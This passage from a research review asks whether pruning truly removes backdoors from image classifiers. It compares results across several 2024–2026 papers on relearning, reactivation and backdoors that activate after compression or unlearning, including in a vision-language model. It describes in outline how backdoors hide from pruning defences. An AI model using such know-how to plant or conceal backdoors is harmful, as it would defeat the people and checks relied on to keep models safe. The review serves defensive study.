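Only Bpp and Narcissus behaved alike in all three columns. WaNet was one of the easiest backdoors to prune from the CIFAR-10 network, but pruning left it intact in the ImageNet200 network. The trigger alone therefore can't determine how easy a WaNet backdoor is to remove.

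The last column differs from the others in several ways. InceptionNeXt is a more recent convolutional design with larger filters, the images are 224 pixels wide instead of 32, and Xu, Koffas and colleagues trained this network with the AdamW optimiser instead of SGD.

The number of classes probably isn't the main cause. Tiny-ImageNet also has 200 classes, and Zheng and colleagues tested CLP on ResNet-18 networks trained on it. CLP reduced the attack success rate from 99.92% to 1.57% for WaNet and from 99.89% to 0.61% for the patch attack, even with a cut-off of 5, which is more lenient than their usual 3.

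A result on CIFAR-10 suggests that the architecture, or the way it was trained, matters. Xu, Koffas and colleagues gave an InceptionNeXt network a clean-label backdoor with the same kind of pattern that AdvDoor uses, and did nothing to hide it from pruning. CLP lowered the backdoor's ASR only from 96.81% to 96.57%, whereas it lowered AdvDoor's from 100% to 6.13% in the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18.

Backdoors in InceptionNeXt may still occupy just as few channels, and CLP may have failed there because those channels are less sensitive than their neighbours. When CLP pruned the network carrying the patch backdoor on ImageNet200, clean accuracy fell from 80.65% to 70.74%, so it was deleting channels that mattered to the ordinary task while missing the ones used by the attack. Training ResNet-18 on ImageNet200 with the same attacks would separate the effect of the dataset from that of the architecture.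 Ranking the channels of both networks using the real trigger would then show whether the number of backdoor channels differs or only how easy they are to find.

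## Does the backdoor stay gone after the identified channels are pruned?

If pruning brings the attack success rate (ASR) close to zero, the trigger no longer works on that network, but the remaining channels may still hold part of the backdoor. If they do, pruning 30 or 41 channels was enough to disable the backdoor, but that count understates how many carried it.

Experiments on pruned networks have had three outcomes, each evidence of something different. In some networks, the attack success rate never falls. In others, it falls, but the trigger still changes activations inside the network. In a third group, it falls and later rises again.

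### When the ASR never falls

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested four pruning methods on CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 networks in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*. Narcissus, a clean-label attack whose trigger resembles the target class, still had an attack success rate (ASR) of 97.52% after Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), which lowered clean accuracy by 4 points, and 99.48% after Reconstructive Neuron Pruning (RNP), which lowered it by 12 points.

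A backdoor's survival after pruning doesn't reveal how many channels it uses. It may use too many to remove, a few that the ordinary task also needs, or a few that the method ranks too low to prune. Hand-set backdoors are a clear case of the last. They can be small, yet those that Hong and colleagues built kept an attack success rate of at least 81% after fine-pruning. They survived because of their location rather than their size, since the researchers tested the edited filters against pruning by activation while building the backdoors and chose different filters if pruning removed any.

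*Temporal Poisoning* (2026) proposes a different reason why a backdoor can survive pruning. It describes a clean-label attack on spiking networks, whose units communicate in pulses. Pruning the least active units of the second-to-last layer, up to a four-point loss of clean accuracy, never lowered the ASR by more than 28 points and often didn't lower it at all. The paper argues that clean-label poisoning never touches the weights, so the network has to learn the trigger with neurons that clean images already use. That may be true of these networks, but the reasoning can't hold in general, because ordinary poisoning doesn't touch the weights directly either, and Channel Lipschitzness based Pruning (CLP) has stopped a clean-label attack.

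### When the trigger still changes the network inside

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, tried to measure how much of a backdoor remains once the ASR is low. Their backdoor existence coefficient compares three networks: the backdoored one (A), the same network after a defence (D), and a clean one (C). They calculate it as follows:

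1. In each layer of the backdoored network, pick the channels with a high trigger-activated change (TAC).
2. Run triggered images through all three networks and record those channels' feature maps.
3. Measure how similar the maps are to the backdoored network's, using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 for identical maps.
4. Rescale the result so that the clean network scores 0 and the backdoored one scores 1, and average over the $N$ layers.

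$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{S^{(l)}_{D,A}-S^{(l)}_{C,A}}{1-S^{(l)}_{C,A}}$$

Here $S^{(l)}_{D,A}$ is the similarity between the defended and backdoored networks in layer $l$, and $S^{(l)}_{C,A}$ is the similarity between the clean and backdoored ones. If these are 0.8 and 0.3, the layer scores 0.5/0.7, or 0.71.

The main tests used seven attacks on CIFAR-10 with a PreAct-ResNet-18. The coefficient stayed well above zero even where the ASR was close to zero, and Zhu, Liang and Wu conclude that the backdoors were dormant rather than gone. However, all six of their defences for image classifiers retrain the network in some way, and none is a pruning method. One of them, FST, had a notably high coefficient. It resets the final scoring layer, so the trigger may still have excited the same channels without the new layer turning that into the target label.

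The coefficient probably overstates how much of the backdoor is left. A defended network starts from the backdoored network's weights, so the two also share most of their ordinary features. A separately trained clean network has different features in the same-numbered channels. The defended network would therefore score above zero even if the backdoor were completely gone.

CKA also subtracts each unit's average over all the images before making the comparison. Since every image in the test has the trigger, a channel that outputs 8 on all of them looks the same as one that always outputs zero. The coefficient therefore mostly measures how the channels vary with the rest of the picture.

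Zhu, Wei and colleagues applied the coefficient to pruned networks after rescaling it. For all seven attacks they measured, the coefficient was higher after ANP than after SAU, a defence that retrains the network on adversarial images. This is partly because pruning leaves the weights of the remaining channels unchanged, so everything before the first pruned layer responds exactly as it did before. Measuring TAC again in the pruned network, with a fixed cut-off, would be a more direct way to count the channels that still respond to the trigger.

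### How quickly pruned networks relearn the backdoor

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested whether a defended network relearns its backdoor unusually fast. They trained the network for five more epochs on a small set of images, a few of which carried the trigger and the target label. On CIFAR-10, the set had 1,000 images, including one to ten with the trigger, depending on the attack. For comparison, they gave the same training to networks that had never been backdoored.

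ANP was the only pruning method they tested. These are its results on CIFAR-10, where SSBA is an attack whose trigger varies from image to image:

| Network | Poisoning rate | Attack | ASR after ANP | ASR after retraining | Never-backdoored network after the same retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 5% | Patch | 4.24% | 100% | 0.20% |
| ResNet-18 | 5% | Blended | 0.30% | 54.93% | 8.12% |
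| ResNet-18 | 5% | SSBA | 0.44% | 82.74% | 1.26% |
| ResNet-18 | 5% | Clean-label patch | 0.92% | 97.92% | 1.33% |
| ResNet-18 | 1% | Patch | 0.60% | 87.11% | 1.50% |
| ResNet-18 | 1% | Blended | 0.29% | 0.82% | 2.77% |
| ResNet-18 | 1% | SSBA | 1.13% | 48.21% | 0.98% |
| ResNet-50 | 5% | Patch | 1.01% | 92.02% | 4.10% |
| ResNet-50 | 5% | Blended | 0.30% | 76.51% | 3.58% |
| ResNet-50 | 5% | SSBA | 2.08% | 85.51% | 3.03% |
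| ResNet-50 | 5% | Clean-label patch | 6.32% | 81.14% | 4.44% |

In ten of the eleven cases the backdoor largely came back, while the never-backdoored networks hardly learned it. The exception is the blended attack at a 1% poisoning rate. Retraining brought that backdoor back to an ASR of about 99.9% after two fine-tuning defences, so ANP seems to have removed it more thoroughly, though this is a single case.

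The defences that retrain the network did no better overall. For the ResNet-18 networks with 5% poisoning, the ASR after the extra training averaged 84% for ANP and between 87% and 98% for the other four existing defences. Only "exact purification", in which the defender fine-tunes on images with the real trigger and their correct labels, kept the ASR low, between 0.4% and 4.9%. A real defender couldn't do this without knowing the trigger.

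Min and colleagues' choice of threshold for ANP may have made the backdoor more likely to return. They tried a range of thresholds and reported the one that best combined a low ASR with high clean accuracy, which favours pruning just enough to stop the attack. For the patch attack on ResNet-18 at 5% poisoning, ANP lowered clean accuracy by 0.29 points, compared with 3.53 in Wu and Wang's original experiments.

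### A retest in which the patch stayed away

Zhu, Wei and colleagues repeated the retraining test with ANP and RNP on CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 networks. The table covers the six attacks that both methods had reduced to an ASR below 5%. Each cell gives the ASR before and after retraining, and the last column is a version of exact purification:

| Attack | ANP | RNP | Fine-tuning with the real trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
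| Patch | 0.60% → 3.60% | 0.66% → 1.66% | 0.10% → 0.00% |
| Blended | 4.30% → 27.50% | 3.80% → 21.60% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| WaNet | 0.60% → 6.90% | 3.10% → 20.70% | 0.30% → 0.10% |
| IAD (input-dependent) | 4.20% → 51.60% | 3.04% → 45.84% | 1.00% → 0.80% |
| SSBA | 0.70% → 44.90% | 0.40% → 92.50% | 0.00% → 26.10% |
| Refool (reflection) | 0.70% → 75.00% | 4.04% → 26.98% | 2.60% → 70.80% |

The patch result contradicts the earlier study, where the same attack returned to 100% after ANP. In the retest, the patch did come back after SAU, from 3.00% to 96.90%, so weak retraining doesn't explain the difference. The pruned channels in these networks therefore seem to have included nearly everything that made the patch easy to relearn.

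One possible reason is that ANP pruned more this time. It lowered clean accuracy by 3.75 points, which would fit if it had also removed backup channels. But RNP didn't lower clean accuracy, and the patch backdoor didn't return after RNP either. The networks also differed in clean accuracy before any defence, which was 90% in the retest and 94% in the earlier study. It isn't clear which difference matters.

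### Would any network learn the trigger this fast?

None of the never-backdoored networks in the table got above 8.12%, so the backdoor's return in the first study can't be explained mainly by a patch being an easy pattern that any network might learn quickly.

That conclusion depends on using very few triggered images. Min and colleagues used five images for the patch trigger on CIFAR-10 and warned that ten would also raise a clean network's attack success rate significantly. With enough examples, the test would measure only how easy the trigger is to learn.

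Refool in the retest may be a case of this. Even after fine-tuning with the real trigger, it returned to 70.80%, close to the 75.00% after ANP. Either that fine-tuning was incomplete or a simulated reflection is easy to learn from a few examples. Either way, Refool's return after ANP is weak evidence that the pruning missed something. The contrast is much clearer for the input-dependent attack, with 51.60% after ANP and 0.80% after fine-tuning with the real trigger.

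The same control weakens the second part of the study by Zhu, Liang and Wu. They searched for small changes to the trigger that would make it work again, without changing the defended network. For the four defences that had reduced the average ASR below 7%, this raised it to between 85% and 96%. But the same search also worked on networks that had never had a backdoor:

| Network and data | ASR, never-backdoored | ASR, defended |
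|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.00% | 93.92% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 68.80% | 85.15% |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 53.33% | 67.14% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 39.76% | 71.04% |

On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, most of the "reactivation" therefore needs no backdoor, and the 9-point gap is better evidence of what the defences left behind than the 93.92% figure. When the search could only query the network, the gap was 3 points (59.93% against 56.98%). Tiny-ImageNet gives the strongest support for a leftover backdoor, with a gap of 31 points.

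Min and colleagues also altered the triggered images instead of retraining the network. This raised the ASR of defended CIFAR-10 networks by 66 points on average but hardly affected clean ones. The low ASR on clean networks is partly a result of the design, because the search penalised alterations that also worked on an exactly purified network, which stood in for a clean one. Without this penalty, the search had worked on clean networks too.

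### Backup channels, broken links and revived channels

If pruned networks relearn the backdoor faster than clean networks learn it, pruning must have left something useful behind. The simplest explanation is redundancy. Suppose the attack succeeds when the target class gets more than 10 points, and twelve channels each add 1 point when the trigger appears. Pruning two channels leaves 10 points and stops the attack, but the other ten still respond to the trigger, so strengthening their connections to the target class by 1% brings it back. If the defender prunes ten channels instead, the connections from the remaining two must become more than five times as strong. If all twelve are pruned, the network has to learn the trigger from scratch, as a clean one would.

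On this account, a fast return means that more channels carried the backdoor than the method pruned. One could test this by pruning progressively more channels, retraining each time, until the pruned network learns the backdoor no faster than a clean one. The number of channels pruned by then would roughly estimate how many help the backdoor in total, not just how many it takes to disable it.

A second possibility is that pruning breaks one link in a chain and leaves the rest intact. In the earlier example, deleting the two middle channels stops the attack, and the last layer may no longer respond to the trigger at all. But the six early channels that detect the patch still work, so retraining only has to create another route for their signal. Measuring the last layer's response to the trigger before retraining would help distinguish this from redundancy, in which the last layer still responds,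 but more weakly.

Pruned channels may also come back. In networks with batch normalisation, ANP masks only a channel's scale and shift parameters and leaves its filter unchanged. If later training can change those parameters, it could switch the channel on again without relearning how to detect the trigger. A ReLU right after the channel may prevent this by blocking the gradient, but in a ResNet many channels are added to a shortcut before the ReLU. Such a return wouldn't mean that the method had missed any channels. Keeping the pruned channels at zero during retraining would prevent it.

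Min and colleagues offer a more general explanation, that defended networks stay too close to the backdoored one. They mixed the weights of the two networks in varying proportions:

$$W(t) = (1-t)\,W_{\text{backdoored}} + t\,W_{\text{defended}}$$

With the existing defences, the attack success rate (ASR) tended to climb above 20% once the backdoored network made up more than half of the mix, whereas with exact purification it stayed low until that share exceeded 80%. PAM, a fine-tuning defence from the same work, pushes the network further from the backdoored one, and its ASR after retraining averaged 4.55% over four attacks on ResNet-18. When Zhu, Wei and colleagues retested PAM, the ASR after retraining averaged 45.18% over ten attacks, so greater distance along this path doesn't reliably prevent the backdoor from returning.

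The mixing test shows less when a network has only been pruned. The remaining channels are identical in both networks, so a mix with 60% of the backdoored weights turns the pruned channels back on at 60% of their strength. If the attack works again, the pruned channels can carry it when weakened, but this isn't evidence that the remaining channels hold a copy of the backdoor.

### Backdoors that compression switches on

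More recent work has found that backdoors can also return after pruning in other kinds of model. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports that after fine-pruning or CLP, LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, needed as few as 50 poisoned examples to regain a high ASR. The comparison didn't include a model that had never been backdoored, so ordinary fast learning could explain some of this. LLaVA-1.5-7B is also far larger than a ResNet-18 and isn't a convolutional classifier.

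Attackers can also design a backdoor to stay inactive until the user compresses the network. *Silent Until Sparse* (Guo, Brau and colleagues, 2026) presents such an attack for a common form of compression that keeps the two largest of every four weights and deletes the others. The attack puts the backdoor in the weights that will be kept and uses the others to cancel its effect until compression deletes them.

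In a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the attack success rate was 2.7% after channel pruning with CLP and rose to 99.9% when the user then compressed the network. Across ten architectures, it was at most 9.5% after CLP and at least 96.9% after compression. The success rate was already low before CLP, so the pruning hadn't stopped a working attack. But the result shows that a network with a low attack success rate after channel pruning can still contain a complete backdoor in its remaining weights.

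Compression doesn't have to follow this fixed pattern. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) describes image classifiers whose backdoors are inactive at 32-bit precision but activate when the user stores the weights in 8 bits. Other backdoors activate when the user deletes the smallest weights. Deleting 10% was enough for most of the architectures tested, but MobileNetV2 required 50%.

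In *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026), machine unlearning, which removes the influence of chosen training images, activates the backdoor. Before unlearning, the CIFAR-10 network's attack success rate (ASR) was low and stayed low as fine-pruning removed more neurons. After unlearning, the ASR was high, and fine-pruning lowered it only after removing so many neurons that clean accuracy fell substantially.

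All three attacks depend on something that suppresses the backdoor, such as weights that cancel its signal. A method that prunes channels by how much they raise the ASR would leave such weights in place, and a count based on that method would not include them.
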